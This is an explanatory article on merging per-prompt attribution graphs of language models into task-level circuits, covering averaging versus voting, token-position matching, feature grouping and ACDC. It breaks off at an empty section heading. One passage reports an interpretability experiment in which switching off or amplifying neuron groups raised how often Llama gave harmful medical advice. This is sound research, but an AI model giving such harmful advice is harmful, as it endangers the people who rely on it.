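# Combining per-prompt attribution graphs into one task-level graph: averaging, union, intersection and thresholds

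## Per-prompt graphs and the two ways to combine them

An attribution graph shows which parts of a language model influenced its output on one prompt. The nodes are parts of the model, each edge runs from one part to another that it affects, and each edge has a score for how much it mattered.

Each such graph covers one prompt. Researchers usually want to know something broader, such as how a model adds numbers or makes a verb agree with its subject, so they compute a graph for each of many prompts and combine them into a task-level graph, often called a task circuit. They can do this in two orders, which can give different graphs from the same scores.

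### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, that measures how well it fits as the next token. Most current models are transformers, which stack layers of two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks process each position separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running sum that passes through the whole model, and add their output back to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that because outputs are added to this stream, any component's output can reach any later component, however many layers lie between them.

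In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) take heads and MLP blocks as nodes and draw an edge from each node to every node that receives its output. By this method, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with twelve layers of twelve heads, has 32,491 edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a researcher can make the graph more detailed by splitting each head into its internal parts, using single neurons as nodes, or giving every token position its own node.

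Attention heads and MLP blocks each do many unrelated jobs, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used smaller units in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a substitute for the MLP blocks whose units, called features, are inactive most of the time and often match something a person can name, such as the word "digital". Their graph has a node for each feature active at each position, and nodes for the input tokens, the output logits and whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. Around a hundred features are active per position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An edge weight is the source feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the target feature, so it measures the source's direct contribution to the target, not to the final answer.

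A component-level graph has the same nodes on every prompt, but a feature-level graph has only the features active on that prompt, so two prompts may give graphs with quite different nodes.

### Scoring the edges on one prompt

The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". It can do this by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified attention heads in GPT-2 small that do roughly this. Some detect that "John" has appeared before, others steer later heads' attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, possibly because this reduces the loss when the model is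 wrong.

Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 IOI prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

To learn what one edge contributes, researchers need a second prompt on which the behaviour goes away. The original is called the clean prompt and the altered version the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, so that the sentence ends "Sally gave an apple to". No name repeats any more, "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely, and the logit difference drops to around zero. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so anything the model computes identically on both prompts cancels out of the comparison. The corrupted prompt therefore affects what the graph covers as much as the clean prompt does.

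Then comes patching. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store what every edge carries. Run it on the clean prompt, overwrite one edge with its stored value, let everything downstream recompute, and read off the logit difference. Say it was 3.5 and is now 2.6. The edge was worth 0.9 to the right answer on this prompt, and that is its edge score:

score = (metric on the clean prompt) − (metric on the clean prompt with this edge patched)

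An edge that feeds one of the contrary heads would get a negative score, because patching it raises the logit difference. Sign conventions vary, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so a helpful edge gets a negative score.

Done literally, this means a separate run of GPT-2 small for each of its 32,491 edges, on every prompt. Most studies estimate instead. Edge attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, multiplies the change in what the edge carries by a gradient:

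score ≈ (*z*′ − *z*) · ∇*L*

Here *z* and *z*′ are the edge's clean and corrupted values, *L* is the loss (the negative of the metric), and the gradient ∇*L* is the rate at which the loss changes when the receiving node's input changes slightly. The formula estimates the effect of a full replacement from the gradient at a single point. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is wrong when the gradient is near zero at the clean prompt but large closer to the corrupted one, so Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Five blends were enough in their tests.

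### Pruning, and checking what is left

Scoring leaves every edge in the graph, so pruning removes the weak ones, either by a cutoff on the score or by a budget, such as the top 500 edges or the top 10% of nodes. Hanna and colleagues select by the absolute value of the score. They note that selecting by signed score would give a circuit that performs better, but would discard components that matter *because* they lower performance. They then delete any node with no incoming or no outgoing edges, and repeat until no such node remains.

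Ameisen and colleagues prune by influence. They sum each node's effects on the output over every path, ignoring sign, and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, often still hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Component-level graphs of IOI prompts can be far smaller. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces only what causes each head to attend where it does, and reports an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges per prompt in GPT-2 small.

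A pruned graph may have lost something essential, and the usual check is faithfulness. Run the model on the clean prompt, but give every edge *outside* the graph its corrupted value. If the behaviour survives, the graph is faithful. Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

where *b* is the full model's score on clean prompts, *b*′ its score on corrupted ones, and *m* the score with only the graph left intact. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the corrupted run has 0 and the graph alone gives 2.8, faithfulness is 0.8. The measure has no ceiling at 1. As Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out, a circuit can outperform the full model, and it can also do worse than having no circuit at all, which gives a negative value.

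The common measure for comparing two graphs is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical graphs and 0 for graphs with no shared edges. It cannot replace faithfulness as a measure. Hanna and colleagues compared two scoring methods whose circuits both overlapped heavily with reference circuits from direct interventions, but one method's circuits were more faithful than the other's.

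### Why anyone wants a single graph

A graph of the apple sentence is evidence about that one prompt, so a claim about IOI needs more prompts. Méloux and colleagues treat an edge's score on one prompt as a single draw from a distribution, and a circuit for the task as a claim about the whole distribution. When they computed patching scores exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which approximates the scores using gradients, it often exceeded the mean. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which looks for the features behind single facts, pools scores over several phrasings of the same fact, citing the noise that comes from relying on one prompt.

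The other reason to combine graphs is the labour of reading them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs take considerable time and effort to understand even after pruning. Li and Subramani computed graphs for 1,000 prompts on each of six tasks, in five models, which is too many to read one at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to read a general graph of their features directly from the model's weights, without using prompts, but found most of the connections hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so strong weights link pairs of features that are never active together, and those weights have no effect. To filter them out, the researchers weighted each connection by how the two features behave over many texts, a calculation they compare to averaging attribution graphs.

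### Six prompts, six edges

The scores form a table with one row per prompt and one column per edge. For 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, the table would have about 32 million entries, and the task is to reduce them to one list of edges. A table of invented numbers with six rows and six columns is enough to show the difficulty.

| Prompt | Template | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* | Edges of size 0.5 or more |
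|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | *a, b, c* |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | *a, b, c* |
| 3 | A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | *a, b, c* |
| 4 | B | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | *a, b, d* |
| 5 | B | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | *a, b, d* |
| 6 | B | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | *a, b, d, e* |
| Signed mean | | 0.85 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.3 | *a, e* |

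A template is a sentence pattern whose names and nouns can be swapped to make many prompts. Wang and colleagues used fifteen of them for IOI. Let template A be the pattern of the apple sentence, and template B the same pattern with the first two names reversed, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". The answer is "Mary" for both. The templates differ in name order because Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuits for IOI prompts depend heavily on it.

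Edge *a* is shared and helps by about the same amount on every prompt, as the final step of copying out a name might. Real graphs seem to have such edges and nodes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traced how models encode concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, found that graphs from different prompts share a core of recurring features but diverge at the periphery.

The score of edge *b* changes sign between templates. This could happen if, whenever a name repeats, the edge pushes the prediction toward whichever name came first. The push would help under template A, where the first name is "Mary", and hurt by the same amount under template B, where it is "John". The edge would be doing the same thing on all six prompts, and its score would change sign only because the score measures help toward the right answer.

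Edges *c* and *d* are template-specific, as if the model had one way to detect the repeated name when it comes second in the opening pair and another when it comes first. Edge *e* has no effect on five prompts but is much stronger than any other edge on the sixth, perhaps because that prompt contains an unusual name. Edge *f* makes a small contribution on every prompt but never reaches the cutoff.

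Real columns vary more than these. The standard deviation of *a* is about 6% of its mean, while Méloux and colleagues measured a standard deviation of half the mean.

The last column shows the pruned graphs. Prompts 1 and 4 share two of their four distinct edges, a Jaccard index of 0.5. Prompts 1 and 6 share two of five, an index of 0.4. Prompts 4 and 6, which come from the same template, differ only in edge *e*, for an index of 0.75.

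### Combine, then cut; or cut, then combine

One way to get a single graph is to average each edge's scores over all the prompts and keep the edges whose average is large enough. Rai and colleagues describe this as the usual workflow, in which researchers keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more.

The alternative is to prune each prompt's graph first and then merge the pruned graphs. A union keeps every edge that appears in any pruned graph, an intersection keeps only the edges that appear in all of them, and a vote keeps the edges that appear in enough of them. Li and Subramani use a vote on nodes instead of edges. They cut each prompt's graph to its top *K*% of nodes, then keep the nodes found in at least *P*% of the pruned graphs.

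Write *s*(*k*, *i*) for the score of edge *k* on prompt *i*, *n* for the number of prompts and *τ* for the cutoff on size. The two procedures are then:

- combine, then cut: keep *k* if | (1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*(*k*, *i*) | ≥ *τ*
- cut, then combine: keep *k* if (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ |*s*(*k*, *i*)| ≥ *τ* ] ≥ *P*

The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the second sum counts the pruned graphs that contain *k*. Setting *P* to 1/*n* gives the union, and setting it to 1 gives the intersection. Only the comparison with *τ* has moved, from outside the sum to inside it.

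In the example, cutting the signed mean at 0.5 leaves *a* and *e*. No prompt has that graph. The closest is prompt 6, whose graph also contains *b* and *d*. On the other five prompts *e* has no effect, so someone who saw only the combined graph would overestimate how often the model uses it. The combined graph also omits *b*, which mattered on every prompt. Pruning each prompt's graph before combining them keeps *b* in all six graphs and *e* in only one.

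Picking a better cutoff doesn't resolve this either. Edge *b* has the lowest signed mean of the six, below even *f*, so any cutoff low enough to include it includes every edge, and averaging can never return {*a*, *b*}. By selection frequency, the share of pruned graphs in which an edge appears, *b* ties with *a* for first, while *e* ranks below *c* and *d*. Any vote that keeps *e* must therefore also keep *b*, *c* and *d*, so voting can never return {*a*, *e*}.

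Each order loses information that the other keeps. Pruning first reduces each score to a yes or a no, so 3.0 counts the same as 0.7, −0.8 counts the same as +0.8, and the steady 0.3 of *f* is dropped no matter how many prompts it appears on. Averaging first keeps size and sign but loses track of which prompts they came from. A mean of 0.5 can come from six prompts at 0.5 or from one prompt at 3.0 and five at zero, and a mean of zero can come from *b*, whose scores cancel out, or from an edge that scores zero on every prompt.

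If all six rows were the same, the mean would equal every row and both orders would return the same graph, so the problem comes entirely from differences between prompts. Rai and colleagues criticize the standard workflow for having no step that checks for such differences, and they give evidence that prompts of a single task can rely on different mechanisms. Averaging can also make the check impossible later, because it needs only a running total for each edge. A researcher who stores the total and discards the rows can no longer tell an edge like *b* from one that was zero on every prompt.

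## Deciding what counts as the same edge in two prompts

To average an edge's score over six prompts, a researcher needs six scores for the same edge. GPT-2 small has the same heads and MLP blocks for every prompt, so edges in a component-level graph can be matched by component. But the model runs each component at every token position, and positions are hard to match across prompts that differ in length and word order. The apple sentence has 14 tokens, so each head runs 14 times on it, and the table's single score for edge *a* already combines those runs. Matching edges is even harder in feature-level graphs, because a feature that matters on one prompt may be inactive on the next, where its edges then have no counterparts.

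Any matching rule treats some edges that differ as the same edge. Their differences are lost before the averaging or voting starts, so no combination rule can recover them.

### Adding up scores over token positions

Most automatic methods for building component-level graphs ignore position. They add up an edge's scores at all the tokens of a prompt and decide once whether to keep the edge. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this standard practice and follow it themselves. Summing over positions is convenient because it gives edge scores that can be compared across prompts even when the tokens don't line up, such as when the fourth token is "John" in one prompt and "store" in another.

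Summing an edge's scores over token positions can hide large scores that cancel. In the worked example, edge *f* scored 0.3 on every prompt, below the cutoff of 0.5. The corrupted prompt changes only the second "John", and later tokens in GPT-2 cannot affect earlier ones, so everything before that name is identical in both runs and scores exactly zero. The 0.3 is therefore the sum of the scores at the last five tokens, "John gave an apple to". Those scores could be 0.06 each, or they could be 1.2 at "John", −0.9 at "to" and zero at the other three, in which case either nonzero score would be large enough to pass the cutoff on its own.

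Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that this cancellation happens inside a single prompt, before scores from different prompts can cancel each other. They also describe an opposite fault, in which many weak scores outrank one strong score. In their illustration, an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another totals 2, while an edge that scores 1.5 at both totals 3, so the edge with the largest single effect ranks lower. Dropping the signs before summing prevents the cancellation but not the second fault, and may make that fault worse, since small scores of either sign then add up.

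Haklay and colleagues measured both effects on IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges under different rules. For cancellation, they compared two rankings. The first summed absolute scores over all positions and prompts. The second summed signed scores over positions within each prompt, then summed the absolute values of those totals over prompts. Of the edges in the top 1%, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, which would be about 55 of the top 325 edges in a graph of 32,491. Some disagreement would arise from the choice of prompts alone, so they also applied the same rule to three subsets of the data, where the rankings differed by 3.9%. In the top 10% of edges, the difference was 12.1% between rules and 2.3% between subsets.

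To measure how much the absolute sum favors edges with many weak scores, they compared it with a ranking by each edge's largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5% between the two rankings, compared with 3.6% between subsets. The treatment of positions therefore changes about one in six of the edges in a small circuit. Determining which ranking is better requires a test of faithfulness.

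Bayat Makou and colleagues found much less cancellation. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models, which are open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones. The researchers computed a separate score for each edge at each position, and summing the signed scores over positions cancelled only 7% to 13% of the total absolute score.

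The two results are compatible. A 10% loss in the total could mean that every edge loses a tenth of its score or that a few edges lose all of theirs, so the total is a poor guide to single edges. The copying task also allows little cancellation. Its clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the last five words, so all earlier positions scored exactly zero in all 75 of the researchers' runs, and the final position alone held 64% to 74% of the total. For IOI, Haklay and colleagues replace all three names, which allows nonzero scores from the first name onward. Bayat Makou and colleagues also had only one score per edge and position for a whole set of prompts, so their figure covers only the cancellation between positions that remained after they combined the prompts.

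The 87% to 93% is therefore best read as the figure for a task with a late, short corruption. A researcher can design such a task, but edges at earlier tokens will then score zero whether or not the prediction depends on them. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that earlier tokens can still affect the prediction through attention.

They also checked whether the same edge works at different positions on different kinds of prompt, which summing over positions would hide. Their prompts came in sets built from rarer or more common words. For edges shared by two circuits, they compared how the scores were spread over the five positions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. It averaged 0.981 to 0.995 between circuits from the same set, depending on the model, and 0.978 to 0.990 between circuits from different sets. The difference was statistically significant in all five models,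 but it amounted to moving one or two percentage points of the score from one position to another, so merging positions lost little information on this task.

### Scoring each position separately

The alternative is to give every component a separate node at every position. This makes the graph far larger. Haklay and colleagues count an average of about 593,000 edges for an IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, and more than 25 million in Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-8B.

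Many of these edges run between positions, but the usual attribution formula covers only edges within a single position. Attention moves information between positions. A head at a given position compares its query vector with the key vector at every position up to and including its own, and uses the results to weight the value vectors at those positions. Haklay and colleagues score an edge between positions by replacing one query, key or value vector with its corrupted version, recomputing that head's output, and multiplying the change by the gradient, as in ordinary edge attribution patching.

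The researchers build the circuit starting from the output at the last token. At each step, they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. At the end, they delete any node with no path back to the input tokens.

Haklay and colleagues first tested position-aware circuits on a task called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 41. All the prompts come from one template and have the same number of tokens, so the eighth token plays the same role in each, and scores can be averaged position by position. They found circuits in GPT-2 small using 500 prompts and tested them on 500 others. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position or at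 none, so much of its size comes from positions where the edge does nothing.

### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

Few datasets are as regular as Greater-Than. In IOI, one prompt may have "to the store" where another has "to the new school", and every later token shifts along by one. Haklay and colleagues deal with this by means of a dataset schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt and together cover all its tokens. Their hand-made schema for IOI divides the apple sentence like this:

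When | Mary | and | John | went | to the store, | John | gave an apple | to

Nine spans replace 14 tokens. A longer gift or destination adds tokens to a span but leaves the number of spans unchanged, so each prompt now has the same nine positions. An edge between two spans gets the sum of the scores of all the token-level edges that run between them, and the dataset score is the average over prompts:

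score of edge *k* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*(*j*, *i*)

where *j* runs over the token-level edges on prompt *i* that fall under *k*. Both sums keep the signs. Opposite scores at "gave" and "apple" still cancel, because the two words share a span, so the schema confines the problem to spans without removing it. To test the finished circuit on a prompt, the researchers translate each span-level edge back into all its token-level edges, which means that one circuit has different sizes on different prompts.

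Where the spans begin and end affects how faithful the circuits are. For Greater-Than, the hand-made schema separates the first two digits of the starting year from the last two. The task depends on this distinction because the answer has to exceed the last two digits. When a language model wrote the schema unaided, it put all four digits in one span. The resulting circuits were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones.

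Haklay and colleagues improved the automatic schemas by using gradients to mark the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. They asked the schema-writing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give these tokens their own spans. Claude wrote each schema from 15 examples and then applied it to the prompts one at a time. Its results could vary widely between runs. Without the marks, it produced valid divisions for 48.1% of the prompts in one IOI dataset in one run and 92.4% in another. The researchers ran the pipeline three times per task and kept the run with the most valid divisions. They discarded invalid divisions but had no automatic way to catch valid ones that put a token in the wrong span. A person who applied the same schemas agreed with 81.5% to 100% of the span assignments, depending on the task and model.

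The paper's main comparison used "hard faithfulness", its term for the share of prompts on which the circuit's top-ranked token matches the full model's. It covered Greater-Than and IOI in GPT-2 small, and IOI and Winobias, a gender-bias task, in Llama-3-8B. In all four cases, circuits with schemas reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits without positions. The paper plots faithfulness against size but gives no single figure for the gain. Automatic schemas with the sensitivity marks did about as well as hand-made ones. For IOI in Llama-3-8B, the choice of schema made little difference, and every schema did better than none.

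The results on Winobias are a reason for caution about very small circuits. Its sentences pair people in two professions, such as a doctor who gives a nurse some apples because "she" has more than she needs. The researchers used only prompts on which Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped, wrong referent for the pronoun. Some of the smaller circuits often gave the correct answer instead, and separating the positions strengthened this effect. A small circuit that distinguishes positions can therefore still leave out what made the model wrong.

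IOI prompts come in two name orders, with the answer first or second (templates A and B of the worked example). Because spans must keep the same order, no schema with a span for each role can cover both. Haklay and colleagues therefore wrote two schemas and treated the two orders as separate datasets. They mention that a schema with both names in one span would cover all the prompts but mix the signals from the two names. For the six-prompt example, their method would give two graphs of three prompts each, and the split would come from the matching step.

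A researcher can also match by role and let the order vary, as Wang and colleagues did by hand for a few important tokens. This can change the outcome without changing any score. Suppose edge *b* carries information from the position of the first name. Matched by order, it is one edge that scores 0.8 on three prompts and −0.8 on the other three, so its mean is 0. Matched by role, it becomes two edges. The edge from the indirect object scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.4, and the edge from the repeated name scores 0, 0, 0, −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, with a mean of −0.4. Edge *b* therefore has the weakest mean in the table when matched by order, but both its halves have stronger means than *d* and *f* when matched by role.

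### Features that appear on only some prompts

Positions can always be matched across prompts, but a feature may be active on only some of them. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature for Texas would be active on a question about Dallas and inactive on one about Oakland, so all its edges would be missing from the Oakland graph.

A partial answer is to ignore where a feature is active and treat all its occurrences as one node. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) do this in *DifFRACT* for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. An image in this model has 1,024 positions, one for each small patch, and a feature for cat eyes may be active at many of them. They add up each feature's contributions over all positions, which reduces a typical graph explaining one image feature's activation from about 10,000 nodes to between 900 and 1,000. They argue that the question is usually which features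 take part, not where.

The merge preserves the total exactly, but Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide cancellation between positions. Because pruning happens after the merge, a feature with large positive effects at some positions and large negative effects at others can look weak and be removed. Each merged node keeps a map of where its feature was active, but activation at a patch doesn't show whether the feature's effect from there was positive or negative.

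They tested the graphs by using them to choose features to suppress. FLUX.1 tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. Suppressing the "red" feature together with three features picked from its merged graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of 240 images, against 36.2% with no intervention. Suppressing it with three features that tended to be active at the same time gave 76.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 82.1%, but destroyed the object in 21.7% of images, against 13.8% with the features from the graph. The interventions changed each feature at every position, which suits a graph with merged positions. The experiment shows that such a graph can be useful, but it didn't include an unmerged graph for comparison, so it can't show how much the merge lost.

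Mazur and colleagues merge nodes within one graph when they share a layer and feature number. The same rule would help across prompts, because a node's identity would no longer depend on the length of the text. It would not help with the Texas feature, which doesn't appear at any position in the Oakland graph.

For that, features need to be grouped into larger units, called supernodes, that have members on most prompts. Researchers have mostly done this by hand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate it by comparing what features do across a set of prompts. Their features are single neurons in the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their procedure has these steps:

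1. Trace a graph for each prompt, and keep only neurons whose contribution exceeds 0.5% of the sum of the five highest output logits.
2. For each surviving neuron, record how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of those logits. These two lists are the neuron's attribution profile on that prompt.
3. For each pair of neurons on each prompt where both survived, compute the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists. Replace negative values with zero and take the harmonic mean of the two.
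4. Average the result over the prompts where both neurons survived. If there are none, set the pair's similarity to zero.
5. Divide the neurons into a chosen number of groups with spectral clustering, a standard method for splitting a network into tightly connected parts.

The harmonic mean of two numbers is zero if either number is zero. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions might have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.5. A plain average would give them a combined similarity of 0.2, but the rule in step 3 gives them 0. The researchers wanted this result because grouping neurons with opposing effects into one supernode would dilute its effect.

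They tested the method on questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" With 64 groups, 0.0% of neuron pairs in the same group had opposite effects on every output. For *k*-means, a common clustering method, the share was 10.3%, and one very large group tended to dominate. But the method's groups are not sharply separated. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members are much closer to their own group than to the next, was 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16. Other versions of the method scored higher but had more groups with opposed members. The researchers set the number of groups by hand, and nothing in the clustering indicates that 64 is the right number.

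Switching groups off gave firmer evidence. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group that promotes capital city names made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off a group for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect on the top answers when switched off alone.

A second experiment shows the benefit of having the same nodes on every prompt. Arora and colleagues took more than 150 rewordings of a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice, sorted the neurons from all the graphs into 20 groups, and scored each group on every rewording. The score of a group active on the word "pills" had a correlation of −0.70 with how often a rewording elicited harmful advice, and that of a group triggered by the word "ridiculous" had a correlation of 0.71.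 Interventions on the original prompt were consistent with these correlations. Switching off the "pills" group raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although 21% of the answers were then incoherent. Doubling the activations of the "ridiculous" group raised the rate from 28% to 90%.

Because of step 4, the grouping can miss neurons that do the same job on different prompts. Edges *c* and *d* of the worked example may both detect the repeated name, but under different templates. If they were neurons, they would never be active on the same prompt, and ADAG would give them a similarity of zero. The Texas and California neurons would also get zero, although a task-level graph ought to show "recall the state" as a single step. Clustering can still group such a pair if both neurons resemble a third that is active on both kinds of prompt, but their similarity of zero to each other makes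 this less likely.

A researcher could avoid this by grouping features by the words they fire on, whether or not they fire together, but this may not be enough. Arora and colleagues traced the activations of a random sample of neurons from every layer of Llama back to the input. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. Two neurons in a later layer that fire on the same word may therefore be responding to quite different things earlier in the input.

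### Comparing wiring patterns without matching edges

Another option is to skip matching and compare only the shapes of the graphs. One way to do this is to count network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur more often in a network than they would by chance. An example is the feed-forward loop, in which one node feeds a second and both feed a third. These loops can be counted without knowing which features occupy the three places, so graphs with no features in common can still be compared. Prompts 1 and 4 of the worked example have a Jaccard index of 0.5, but if *c* and *d* connect to the rest of the graph in the same way, the two graphs have the same shape.

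An attribution graph has no cycles, because information flows only forward through the layers. Any three nodes that are all connected to each other must therefore form a feed-forward loop, so a high count of these loops may show only that the graph is densely connected. A fair baseline is a set of random graphs that also have no cycles and have as many connections per node.

Even with a good baseline, comparing circuits by shape may miss differences that matching their edges would find, because measures of shape do not record which particular edges a circuit has. Bayat Makou and colleagues computed several such measures for their 75 circuits, including density (the share of possible edges that are present) and clustering (how much a node's neighbours tend to be connected to each other). Which model a circuit came from explained 93% of the variation in density and 68% of the variation in clustering,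 while the rarity of the words in the prompts had no significant effect on any of the measures. But when the researchers matched the circuits edge by edge, circuits from the same set of words overlapped slightly more than circuits from different sets, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index.

Two unrelated tasks could also produce graphs with the same motifs, so similar shapes are weak evidence that a model does the same thing on two prompts. Comparing shapes doesn't yield a task-level graph either, because it doesn't identify which edges to keep.

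### Missing edges and edges that score zero

Once the edges are matched, the table of scores will usually have gaps, which must be filled with some value before taking a mean. An entry can be zero because someone patched the edge and nothing changed. It can be blank because one of the edge's features was inactive, the prompt lacks the span where the edge would start, or pruning removed the edge and only the pruned graph was saved.

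Suppose that the six-prompt table describes features, and that the zeros for *c*, *d* and *e* come from inactive ones. The mean can count those prompts as zeros or leave them out:

| Edge | Prompts where active | Mean over all six | Mean where active |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| *b* | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| *d* | 3 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| *e* | 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| *f* | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

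With a cutoff of 0.5, counting the gaps as zeros keeps *a* and *e*, while leaving them out also keeps *c* and *d*. The mean with zeros equals the mean without them multiplied by the share of prompts on which the edge is active, so it mixes how strong an edge is with how often it occurs.

Zero is a defensible entry for an inactive feature because, in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge's weight is zero whenever its source feature is inactive. With zeros included, the mean over all prompts estimates what the edge contributes to an average prompt in this set. But that mean depends on which prompts are in the set. Adding six more prompts without the unusual name would halve the mean of *e* to 0.25, even though its weights in the original prompts would be unchanged. The mean where active doesn't have this problem, but for *e* it is based on a single prompt.

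A gap left by pruning is different because the edge did have a score, and zero is the wrong value for it. For example, an edge that scores 0.9 on three prompts and 0.4 on three others has a true mean of 0.65. Pruning at 0.5 deletes the three lower scores. Counting the gaps as zeros gives a mean of 0.45, which is below the cutoff, while leaving them out gives 0.9. From the saved graphs, we can tell only that each deleted score was between −0.5 and 0.5, so the true mean is between 0.2 and 0.7.

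Published methods differ in how they handle prompts where a span or neuron is missing. Haklay and colleagues let a span be empty when a prompt has no words for it, and their formula divides by the total number of prompts, so an empty span counts as a zero. Arora and colleagues average similarity only over prompts on which both neurons survived pruning, so two neurons that behave alike on the one prompt they share get the same similarity as two that behave alike on a hundred. If two neurons share no prompt, their similarity is zero, which treats a lack of evidence as evidence that they are different.

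In a component-level graph with summed positions, every edge has a score on every prompt, so a researcher who saves the scores before pruning has no missing scores to fill in. For features, the researcher only needs to store the sum of each edge's scores and the number of prompts on which the edge was active. These are enough to calculate the edge's mean score over all prompts and its mean over only the prompts where it was active.

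## How ACDC and edge attribution patching average over a dataset

Most published task-level graphs come from methods that take a set of prompts and return a single list of edges, without reporting a score for each edge on each prompt. These methods combine the prompts at different points. ACDC averages the effect of deleting an edge before deciding whether to delete it. Edge attribution patching averages edge scores, and Edge Pruning averages a training loss.

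### ACDC makes one decision per edge

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, is the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced to automate a search that researchers had been doing by hand. It needs a set of clean prompts, a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold *τ*. It then works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and sort its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At the first node, take one incoming edge and replace its activation with the value from the corrupted prompt. All edges deleted earlier keep their corrupted values too.
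3. Run every prompt through this graph, measure how far the output is from the full model's output on each, and average over the prompts.
4. If the average is less than *τ* above that of the current graph, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Go on to the node's next incoming edge, and then to the next node, until no edges remain to test.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the pruned graph gives it *q*(*t*), then

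KL = Σₜ *p*(*t*) · log [ *p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*) ]

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. Write *H* for the graph at the current step and KLᵢ for the divergence on prompt *i*. The rule for edge *k* is then:

delete *k* if (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ KLᵢ(*H* without *k*) − KLᵢ(*H*) ] < *τ*

ACDC combines results across prompts before deciding whether to cut each edge, so an edge that is vital on a few prompts and useless on the rest is either kept or cut for the whole dataset. Each deletion changes the graph in which ACDC tests the next edge.

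In their main IOI experiment, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from one template, so there were few differences between prompts for averaging to obscure. The run took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU, although runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### Average KL and average logit difference

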